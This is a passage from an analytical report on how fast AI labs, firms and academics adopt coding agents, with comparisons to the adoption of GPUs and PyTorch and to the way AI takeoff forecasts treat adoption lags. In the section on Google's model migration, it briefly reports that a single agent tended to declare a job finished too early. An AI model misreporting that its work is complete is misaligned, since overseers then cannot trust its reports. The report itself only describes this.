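The earlier number in each pair comes from people's memories. The Anthropic questionnaire used 20-point bands, so the rise from 28% to 59% is only about a band and a half. Because it asked about use of "Claude/other AI tools" at work a year before, people who had joined Anthropic since then were presumably describing their previous jobs. Some of the rise may therefore come from people moving to a company that uses AI more.

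Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer. About half the responses came from posts in Slack channels, and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, of whom 31% replied. According to Anthropic's code records, engineers merged 67% more pull requests a day when the company adopted Claude Code. That makes a large increase in use believable, but it doesn't confirm the survey's exact figures.

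### One agent in three settings

Johnston and colleagues compared Codex use up to June 11, 2026 among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's own staff. The first two rows of the table cover everyone who used either Codex or ChatGPT over 28 days. The last two cover Codex users over one week.

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
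| Used Codex at all | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Share of output tokens that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a skill (a saved set of instructions) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The token shares exaggerate how completely people have switched from chat to Codex. An agent can write thousands of lines for a single request, so someone who chats as much as ever but also runs a few agents will produce nearly all their tokens in Codex.

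Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people would use it in similar ways wherever it was available. The large differences in use suggest that workplace factors also matter, such as access to files, managers' expectations, skills and how work is reviewed.

OpenAI's different mix of jobs can't explain the whole gap, because it also appears among engineers. In outside organisations, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, while the average for OpenAI's engineers had passed 90% by March. But an outside engineer who preferred Claude Code or Cursor would look like someone who hadn't adopted agents, because the study covered only OpenAI's products. OpenAI's staff have much less reason to use those tools, so the real gap is probably smaller.

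Use within outside organisations was also very concentrated. Codex produced 88.3% of all the tokens that engineers there generated but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, because a minority of engineers used it so much that they accounted for most of the total.

The study suggests that outside organisations were roughly six to eleven months behind OpenAI. Their pattern of use in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI's in the second half of 2025, with engineers using agents the most and other departments behind. They won't necessarily catch up on the same schedule, because OpenAI worked hard to spread Codex.

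In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time, but Codex also became easier for non-programmers to use during the study. Once the product was good enough and the company pushed it, these departments switched within weeks.

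### Ordinary firms and academics

Estimates of how many ordinary firms use AI range from a quarter to more than two thirds. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the latest Census Bureau figure of 25.0% of US establishments, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI.

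Some of the disagreement comes from how the surveys treat small firms. The Census study *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighted by number of employees, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23% of those with one to four, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

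Changes in the survey questions make trends hard to follow. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The 25.0% figure probably includes answers to that version, which may have confused some respondents.

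Adoption seems to be speeding up. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 fairly closely matched their use of AI by the end of June. But the latest Census figure for AI use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

None of these surveys measures use comparable to OpenAI's. The Census survey counts a firm as a user if it used AI for any purpose in the past two weeks. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey personally used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

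Surveys of employees allow a slightly closer comparison with labs. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August, and 32% used it at least weekly. In the technology sector, 44% used it daily. That is probably the fairest comparison with a lab, though asking a chatbot one question a day counts as daily use.

Many people who use AI still see little change in their organisation. In workplaces that had introduced it, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, while 37% reported any effect on their company's operating profit.

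Academics are a useful comparison because many do the same kinds of work as lab researchers, such as writing code to analyse data, without the lab's advantages. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. AI had helped 81% of them with their research at some point, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week.

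The share using agents was 39% among economists and 4% in education research. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the rate of tenured professors. People at leading universities were 40% more likely to use them than people elsewhere, and those with typically male names were more than twice as likely as those with typically female names. The gender difference remained when Anthropic compared people in the same discipline and at the same career stage.

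Lack of suitable work can't be the only reason so few respondents had adopted agents. Of those who used AI but not agents, 77% already used it to write code. They were still copying code in and out of a chatbot, though an agent could have done at least some of that work.

The true share among social scientists was probably below 20%, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude. But the survey counted only command-line agents, so it would have missed people who used a desktop app. The timing also makes academics look further behind than they were. In February, the median OpenAI researcher was still spending close to nothing on agents, so much of the gap between the two groups opened over the following six months.

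### Differences between colleagues

OpenAI's two spending figures imply that the heaviest-using tenth of researchers use more than twice as much inference as the entire lower half, and probably much more. In a group of 100 researchers with the same distribution, the top ten would use at least $70,000 of inference a day in total, while the bottom 50 would use about $30,000 at most.

Running times varied even more. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. These figures include staff outside research, so some of the variation comes from people having different jobs.

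In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 14% of respondents, or about 18 people, said Claude had more than doubled their productivity. Teams used Claude for different things. Building new features, often to run extra experiments, made up 55% of Claude Code use on the pre-training team, which helps train new models. Understanding code made up 49% of the security team's use, and debugging made up 52% of non-technical employees' use. These percentages show how each team divided its use of Claude, not how much the team used Claude or gained from it. But an agent that gets better at writing new features will help the pre-training team more than the security team.

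Google's engineers may be just as divided, although the evidence is poor. In April 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge, citing a friend who was a technical director there, wrote that about 20% of Google's engineers were heavy users of agents, 20% refused to use them, and the other 60% used chat-style tools. Yegge said most of the industry had the same split. In replies collected by Willison, Addy Osmani of Google said more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agents every week, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". Yegge later said other Google employees had anonymously backed up his claim.

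Both sides could be partly right. Osmani didn't say how many software engineers Google has or how much the 40,000 used their agents, and someone who runs one agent once a week counts as a weekly user. Yegge relied on a single friend and then on people who chose to contact him. Google could settle the matter by publishing a distribution like OpenAI's.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose five members of a ten-person team work three times as fast with AI and the other five gain nothing. If everyone has their own project, the team produces twice as much. But if every project has to pass through all ten members in turn, and each used to spend a day on it, the five fast members now need a third of a day each and the other five still need a whole day. The project takes about 6.7 days instead of ten, a speedup of only 1.5x.

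The team may not even finish more projects each month, because each slow member can still handle only one project a day, and half-finished projects pile up. To avoid this, the fast members would have to take over some of their colleagues' steps. If they could take over any step, the team could get back to producing twice as much.

The table shows how differently the two kinds of work respond when some people improve.

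| Speed of each half of the team | Separate projects | Projects that pass through everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3x and 1x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 6x and 1x | 3.5x | 1.7x |
| 3x and 1.5x | 2.25x | 2x |
| 2x and 2x | 2x | 2x |

Making the heavy users twice as fast hardly speeds up shared projects. Getting everyone else from 1x to 1.5x, perhaps with some training, helps much more.

Researchers at a frontier lab can try out early ideas more or less separately. But according to OpenAI, to get an improvement into a major model they have to design it, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and integrate it into the main training run, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. A lab can reduce the problem by giving the slowest steps to people who are good at using agents, if they know enough about the work.

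The spread also affects how to read survey results. The 4x that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview was a geometric mean, which would be the same whether everyone worked 4x as fast or half worked 16x as fast and half gained nothing. In the second case, separate projects would go 8.5x as fast on average, but a project that passed through everyone in turn would go only about 1.9x as fast.

### Whether heavy use causes the gains

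Whether a lab should push its light users to use AI more depends on why they use it less. Anthropic found that respondents who used Claude more also reported larger productivity gains. Using it more may have made them more productive, but they may also have used it more because their tasks suited it.

Two hypothetical researchers use agents only where they help, and work twice as fast on those tasks. Agents suit 80% of the first researcher's work and 20% of the second's, so the first works about 1.67x as fast overall and the second about 1.11x. In a survey, the researcher who used AI more would show the larger gain. But if the second researcher also used agents for 80% of their work, and the unsuitable tasks they gave to agents took 20% longer, much like the tasks in METR's early-2025 trial, their work as a whole would take 2% longer than without AI.

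People who adopt agents early may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. The social scientists who used agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had started only about 10% more empirical projects and had not clearly submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that the agent users may have been more productive even before they adopted agents. It is running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, which should provide much better evidence of whether agents increase researchers' output.

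Some evidence suggests that habit and a lack of encouragement hold people back. In organisations that have introduced AI, Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. That may be because managers encourage AI where it is already useful. The change among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff is harder to explain that way, since their tasks can't have changed much in a month. This suggests that many light users could use agents a lot more, although Johnston and colleagues measured tokens and not whether the extra use helped.

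At OpenAI, the researcher at the 90th percentile of inference use consumes nearly 12 times as much as the median researcher, but is unlikely to be 12 times as productive. Some research suits many agents at once, such as trying dozens of versions of the same idea. But staff with no usage limit have little reason to stop adding agents until the next one is worth almost nothing to them, even though the chips it runs on could have run someone else's experiment.

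## How quickly machine learning researchers took up GPUs and PyTorch

AI researchers have already been through two big changes of tools. Between about 2009 and 2014 they moved their neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs, and from 2017 PyTorch became the programming framework most of them used. Both changes took years, while electricity and computing took decades to spread. They are also a closer guide to how researchers will adopt coding agents, because the same profession went through them, sometimes at the same companies.

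### Graphics chips and AlexNet

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips designed to draw images. They do many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, a software platform that made its GPUs much easier to program for other purposes. By about 2009, a few researchers were training neural networks on NVIDIA GPUs.

Huang, in *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, puts the speedup from GPUs at 10 to 20 times and describes how 12 of them matched the 2,000 ordinary processors that Google had used to recognise cats in videos. Huang runs NVIDIA, which sells the chips, but a 2015 review in *Nature* by three leading researchers gave the same range.

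But in 2009 most computer vision researchers didn't use neural networks, so they had no use for a chip that trained such networks ten times as fast. Results from ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, changed their minds. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a large neural network that it had trained on two GPUs in five to six days, according to NVIDIA (2015). The right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 16.4% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

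The team counts below come from the organisers' own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) covers the use of deep (many-layered) networks up to 2012, and *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the GPU counts for 2012 and 2014.

| Year | Teams | Use of deep networks | Entries using GPUs |
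|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | None | No count |
| 2011 | 4 | None | At least 1 |
| 2012 | 6 | One team | 4 |
| 2013 | 24 | Vast majority of entries | No count |
| 2014 | 36 | Almost all teams | 110 |

The 110 in 2014 must be entries, since only 36 teams competed that year. They made up about 89% of the 123 entries submitted. The GPU entry in 2011 came from an Amsterdam team that used GPUs to train an older kind of classifier.

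Half of the contestants were using GPUs about four years after 2009, and nearly all of them were after five years. This was one and two years after AlexNet, respectively. For the first three years, the main obstacle was that most researchers didn't yet believe in the method that GPUs made faster.

These counts are weaker evidence of how quickly established groups changed their methods, because most of the 2013 teams were newcomers. The Amsterdam team, which had competed since 2011, won the 2013 object detection contest mainly with hand-designed image features and used a neural network only to adjust the scores. In 2013 and 2014, NVIDIA also provided GPUs to teams that needed them, which must have made switching easier.

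Using GPUs required a good deal of new software. According to Packt, the Toronto team wrote its own fast GPU code, which Alex Krizhevsky, its lead student, then shared as cuda-convnet. Frameworks such as Theano, Caffe and Torch let researchers describe a network without writing GPU code. In 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of fast routines that any framework could use.

Google needed GPUs less because it already had another way to train large networks. *TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga, 2015) describes DistBelief, a system Google developed in 2011 that spread training over thousands of processor cores. Google used it to train Inception, the network that won the 2014 classification contest.

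### PyTorch's share of research papers

Google released TensorFlow, DistBelief's successor, in November 2015. DeepMind, which Google owned, had used Torch for nearly four years. In April 2016 it announced that it would use TensorFlow for all future research (Kavukcuoglu, 2016, *DeepMind moves to TensorFlow*). Its staff had spent six months testing TensorFlow by rebuilding more than a dozen projects in it. The decision was fast, but it applied only to new work and favoured the parent company's product.

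Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017. PyTorch code ran line by line like ordinary Python, so a researcher could pause a model at any point and inspect its values. TensorFlow users had to define the whole computation before running it, which made mistakes harder to find. Google also kept changing the commands they had to learn.

Horace He, then a student at Cornell, measured researchers' switch from TensorFlow to PyTorch in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, published in The Gradient, by searching every paper from the major conferences for the two names. The percentages below are PyTorch papers as a share of papers that used either framework.

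| Conference | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 41% | 69% |
| ACL (language) | 43% | 76% |
| NAACL (language) | 26% | 76% |
| ICLR (general) | 31% | 57% |
| ICML (general) | 37% | 57% |
| All five | 38% | 67% |

Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning* reports 166 PyTorch papers and 74 TensorFlow papers at a sixth conference, NeurIPS, in 2019. PyTorch had 69% of the combined total, but TensorFlow had been ahead there a year earlier.

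A straight line between the two yearly totals crosses 50% in late 2018, just under two years after PyTorch's release. Researchers do the work months before a conference, so they probably reached the halfway point a little sooner. Python Programming Learning Circle's *PyTorch vs TensorFlow in 2022* reports that PyTorch's share of papers at leading venues rose from 7% to nearly 80%. It would have reached that level about five years after its release.

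Horace He's method left out papers that mentioned both frameworks and papers with an author at Google or Facebook. That makes it a better measure of what researchers choose when their employer doesn't own one of the options, but it doesn't cover two of the largest AI employers. A simpler count, in O'Reilly's *One simple graphic*, gives a lower figure of rough parity, with about 1,800 papers mentioning each framework in the first half of 2019. It counted every mention, so a paper that compared the two would have appeared in both totals.

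In The Gradient's counts across the five conferences, PyTorch papers rose from 167 to 588, while TensorFlow papers rose slightly, from 278 to 285. That is less dramatic than its conclusion that researchers were "abandoning TensorFlow". Some researchers surely switched, but much of PyTorch's growth may have come from people who were new to these conferences or had used some other framework, much as newcomers brought neural networks to ImageNet.

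### Individual switching and shared code

Someone starting a new paper can pick a framework for that project alone. Moving a codebase that many people share is much harder, because somebody has to rewrite it while everyone else keeps working.

Suppose a new framework saves a researcher half a day a week and takes five days to learn. A researcher working alone gets those days back in ten weeks. A lab of fifty researchers with a shared codebase would save 25 days a week, but ten engineers would first have to spend 20 weeks, or 1,000 working days in total, rewriting the code. The researchers would also spend 250 days learning the framework, so the lab would break even 50 weeks after the rewrite ended and 70 weeks after it began.

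OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in January 2020, three years after PyTorch's release. It had previously let projects use whichever framework suited them. OpenAI (2020) said it switched mainly to make research more productive at scale on GPUs, and reported that PyTorch had cut the time to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. It also wanted to make it easier for staff to share fast versions of their models.

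Many OpenAI teams had already moved to PyTorch by the time of the announcement, so it partly confirmed choices individuals had made. Shared code was further behind, as OpenAI was still writing the software that would let PyTorch use some of the company's own specialised GPU routines.

Facebook created PyTorch but still needed years to move its own products to it. Its researchers liked the early versions, but production models ran on a different framework, Caffe2. By June 2021, more than a year into the migration, 93% of new models for identifying and analysing content used PyTorch, according to Facebook (2021). For each existing model, it could take engineers up to a few weeks just to check that the PyTorch version behaved like the original. Facebook built tools to help teams decide whether to move a model or replace it.

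The gap was widest at Google. Its researchers built another framework, JAX, which the company first released in December 2018 (Johnson, 2020, *JAX*). JAX can automatically run a calculation over many examples at once and compile it for GPUs or for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Budden and Hessel (2020) report in *Using JAX to accelerate our research* that DeepMind's researchers had adopted JAX widely over the previous year, less than five years after choosing TensorFlow. Engineers had made the change easier by designing Haiku, a library for JAX, to resemble the TensorFlow library people already knew. Hundreds of researchers at DeepMind and Google were using Haiku.

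In March 2026, more than seven years after JAX's release, Google still had thousands of models to move from TensorFlow. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* that moving them by hand would take hundreds of years of expert engineering time. Google probably had little reason to hurry with products that worked, but the migration is also technically difficult. TensorFlow tracks some values in the background that programmers must pass explicitly in JAX. Default settings also differ. A small constant in one common type of layer is 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, a library for JAX, so a line-by-line translation could run without errors and still give different results.

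Agents are now making such migrations much faster. Nikolov and colleagues split the job between an agent that plans, one that hands out the steps and one that writes code, because a single agent tended to lose track or declare the job finished too early. On complex YouTube models, the system was 6.4 to 8 times as fast as migration by hand. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, say this cut the work on each model from several engineer-months to a few weeks, followed by expert review. The system checks the result by searching for inputs on which the outputs of the old and new layers differ most.

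If agents made the rewrite in the earlier example 6.4 times as fast, the lab would break even after about 19 weeks instead of 70. Even so, TechInformed's *Google moves to make TPUs feel native to PyTorch* reports that Google is adapting TPUs to suit organisations that already use PyTorch, so Google isn't counting on everyone else to rewrite their code.

The table sets out how long each change took, counted from the date in the second column.

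| Change | Counted from | Half of users | Nearly all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs among ImageNet contestants | About 2009 | 4 years | 5 years |
| The same change, counted from AlexNet | 2012 | 1 year | 2 years |
| PyTorch in conference papers | January 2017 | Just under 2 years | Nearly 80% after about 5 years |
| PyTorch at OpenAI | January 2017 | Unknown | Company standard after 3 years |
| PyTorch in Facebook's new content models | January 2017 | Unknown | 93% after nearly 4.5 years |
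| JAX among DeepMind researchers | December 2018 | Perhaps 2 years | Unknown |
| JAX in Google's older models | December 2018 | Unknown | Thousands still to move after 7 years |

### How coding agents differ

Coding agents should spread among individual researchers faster than PyTorch did. An agent can work in a lab's existing framework, so a researcher can start using one within an hour, without rewriting the codebase. If it does badly on one task, they can do that task by hand and try the agent again on the next. Researchers using agents also depend less on their colleagues' choices. PyTorch users benefited a lot from other people's PyTorch code, and early adopters had less of it to use.

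The evidence so far is mixed. The median OpenAI researcher went from barely using agents to using them heavily in about six months of 2026. But Claude Code came out in February 2025, and measured from then, adoption took about 18 months, only slightly less than PyTorch took to reach half of papers. The right starting point is debatable, as it was for GPUs, because the agents of early 2025 were not clearly better than working by hand.

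Agents also change the job more than PyTorch did. Researchers who moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch still wrote and debugged the code, with less trouble, while those who move to agents spend more time describing work and checking it. In this, agents are more like deep learning, which replaced the hand-designed features that vision researchers had spent years learning to build. Even that change took only a year or two after AlexNet, but much of it came from newcomers, and a lab that wants results this year mostly has to rely on the people it already employs.

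The benefit of agents is also harder to see than that of neural networks. AlexNet won a public contest by almost ten percentage points, and anyone could compare the scores. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. Sceptics may therefore resist agents for longer than they resisted neural networks, while enthusiasts may keep using agents for work where they don't help.

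Labs still have to change shared systems, even if they can keep their codebase as it is. A researcher can start using an agent on their own but can't rewrite the review rules or give the agent permission to launch training runs. Those changes need agreement between teams, as Facebook's migration did, though they should take far less time than converting thousands of models.

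## How forecasts treat the lag

Forecasts of AI-driven research have to translate what a model can do into how fast a lab makes progress. An adoption lag delays the speed-up and therefore the next model. The main forecasts rarely estimate this delay separately. Some include it in another parameter, and others assume that labs use each new ability immediately.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. The model's three main inputs are spending on chips for the largest training run, the computing power each dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. Their product is called effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000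 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the research that improves chips and algorithms. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* models this with equations that combine capital, human labour and effective compute separately for hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, and the work goes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast. Running many more copies of the AI can raise the speedup to as much as 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. With half the tasks automated, the work goes between two and eight times as fast, before allowing for any shortage of chips for experiments.

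Davidson lists the assumption of "no lag between developing and deploying AI" among the model's limitations. But the definition of the milestones allows for a delay of up to a year. Under that definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from changing their workflows to use it and could finish the changes within a year if they made them a priority. AI could therefore reach a milestone in the model a year before an organisation gets any benefit.

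Davidson then adjusted the results by hand, generally making takeoff about 30% longer. The adjustment accounts for delays in using AI for AI research, in moving people to other work, and in jobs the model leaves out, such as gathering data. Davidson didn't expect large lags in AI research itself, because it faces fewer regulations than customer-facing work and has no customers who distrust AI.

A shrinking lag can also make AI progress look faster than it is. Weak AI may need a lot of reorganisation around it, while AI that can do a whole job needs less. Suppose AI takes 60 months to go from being able to do 20% of the work to all of it, and the lag shrinks from 12 months to one over that time. The benefits then go from 20% to 100% in 49 months.

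A simplified version of the model gives a rough estimate of a fixed lag's effect. It uses Davidson's best guess that going from 20% to 100% would take 12 years if nobody used AI for research, and assumes that research goes 1/(1 − x) times as fast once AI does a share x of it. If labs use each ability immediately, takeoff lasts 4.8 years, close to the five years in Davidson's full model. With a lag of six or 12 months, research goes only as fast as AI from that much earlier would have allowed.

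| Lag | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 6.3 |

The one-year lag lengthens takeoff by a year and a half, or about 30%, because the slowdown also delays the better models that would have sped up research. Davidson's adjustment is the same size, but it covers other delays as well.

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Epoch AI's GATE model similarly divides research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, and its median parameters give artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2034. GATE also tracks how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress, so slow adoption by ordinary firms, as well as by labs, could push back its forecast dates.

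METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the wider economy and assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research. It uses the same 1/(1 − x) rule, under which the same gap in adoption reduces the speed-up more as AI improves. A lab that could automate 90% of its research but automates only 80% gets a speed-up of 5x instead of 10x. If it could automate 99% but automates only 89%, it gets about 9x instead of 100x.

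### From benchmark trends to measured speed-ups

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. To estimate when AI would automate all coding, the project extended METR's trend in task horizons until it reached a "superhuman coder". It also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way. Halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the speed-up would be the square root of its final value, so 4x if the final value were 16x. The assumed speed-up depends only on AI's ability, so it leaves no time for a lab to learn to use a model.

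In December 2025 the project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are computing power and human labour. It treats coding, which affects how fast a lab can carry out experiments, separately from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With median parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

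About two of those five years came from reducing AI's modeled effect on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model did not account for discoveries getting harder to make, and a bug had inflated the early speed-ups. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for experiment compute, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. Smaller early speed-ups delay progress much as an adoption lag would, though none of these changes is itself an adoption lag.

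Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wrote at the time that the speed-up from AI would be a much better trend to extrapolate than task horizons, if the data existed. The project started using that trend in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what task horizon would be long enough to replace a lab's programmers, or whether any would be.

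The simplest version of the new method takes the speed-up in coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2x and a doubling time of five months. To reach 20x, the point at which a lab would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

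The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up. Kokotajlo thought the present speed-up could hardly be lower than 1.04x, the low end of the range METR had found in its later trial. The same calculation gives about 44 months from that starting point and 13 months from the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring.

This method accounts for adoption lags without mentioning them, because it starts from speed-ups that labs already get, which reflect today's lag. A constant lag of six or 12 months doesn't change the date at which labs reach 20x; it only means that a model capable of providing that speed-up exists that much earlier.

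A changing lag does affect the answer. Suppose labs cut their lag from six months to three over the past year. They would have absorbed 15 months of model improvement in those 12 months. The apparent five-month doubling time would really be 6.25 months, and if the lag then stayed at three months, reaching 20x would take about 27 months instead of 21. A growing lag would have the opposite effect.

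*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the project now forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast therefore excludes voluntary delays, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer.

### Once AI does the research

When AI does all the research, each round of improvement might take only weeks, so even a short delay could matter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this stage with experiment compute held fixed. In the model, better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better AI. One parameter is the "initial speed-up" in software progress when a lab first deploys AI that can automate AI research, and another determines whether progress then accelerates or slows down.

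Because the model starts at deployment, a lag of 6 or 12 months before that point moves everything back by the same amount. A lag in every round would slow progress more. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four months, the first five would take about 11 months in total. If a lab also needed two months to put each doubling to use before starting on the next, the five would take about 21 months. Later doublings would still take at least two months each, however good the AI became.

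Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a lab needs to train a model with a better algorithm before benefiting from it. Training time is a bottleneck rather than an adoption lag, but it slows the feedback loop in the same way as the two months in the example. Adding it to the model made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, suspected that real research has further steps the model still leaves out, and therefore set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

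### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations change slowly, even when a technology works. The slow spread of electricity and computers supports this argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect change across the economy to take decades. Their argument is less convincing for a frontier lab that uses its own product, since OpenAI's researchers adopted agents within months. A lab's shared code and security rules change more slowly, but they don't take decades.

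Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold labs back by limiting their funding. Labs pay for chips with revenue from customers and money from investors, who expect more revenue later. If customers took decades to find uses for AI, labs might not be able to afford enough computing power for their agents' experiments.

So far, AI companies' revenue has grown far too quickly for slow adoption to hold back their research by limiting their funds. The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year for several years, and its forecasters expected a slowdown to between five and seven times a year. Firms can pay for AI without reorganising around it, so this growth doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow. But for now, their argument gives little reason to expect slow progress inside a lab.

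### How the forecasts compare with events

Davidson's model predicted progress that was too slow because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. Lags had little to do with the error. The AI Futures Project found that, with newer data, the same model predicts artificial general intelligence in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of around 2040.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised this to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

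In December 2025 the forecasters moved their date for full coding automation later, but they soon began moving it earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid 2028 within about three months.

In August, AI's effect on research speed was further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood when the scenario began. Three months later, the 1.7x acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic put it five months ahead. Some of this reversal may come from better information, since the August figure was an outside guess and METR had seen internal data.

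Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. That fits the 1.18x implied by his April estimate for Redwood Research, and it may have been right in the spring. One of Lifland and colleagues' new calculations assumes an AI speed-up of 1.2x in May. By November, 1.3x was at the bottom of METR's range for how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, though that range also includes acceleration from causes other than AI.

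Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier.

### What changed in November 2026

Less than three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. Lifland and colleagues now all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

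They reached the new date by several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a combined measure of model ability.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
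| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that give 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, so the dates they give could be too late. The dates could also be too early if Anthropic's adoption lag was shrinking. Lifland and colleagues infer that recent ECI points have each added more to research speed than earlier points did. Later improvements may be more useful for research, for instance because an agent that rarely gets stuck needs much less supervision. But researchers may also have been learning to use abilities that their models already had. In that case, some of the recent acceleration is a one-off gain that will stop when they catch up.

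Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. Only a test with an unchanged model could distinguish between the two explanations, and labs can rarely run such a test.

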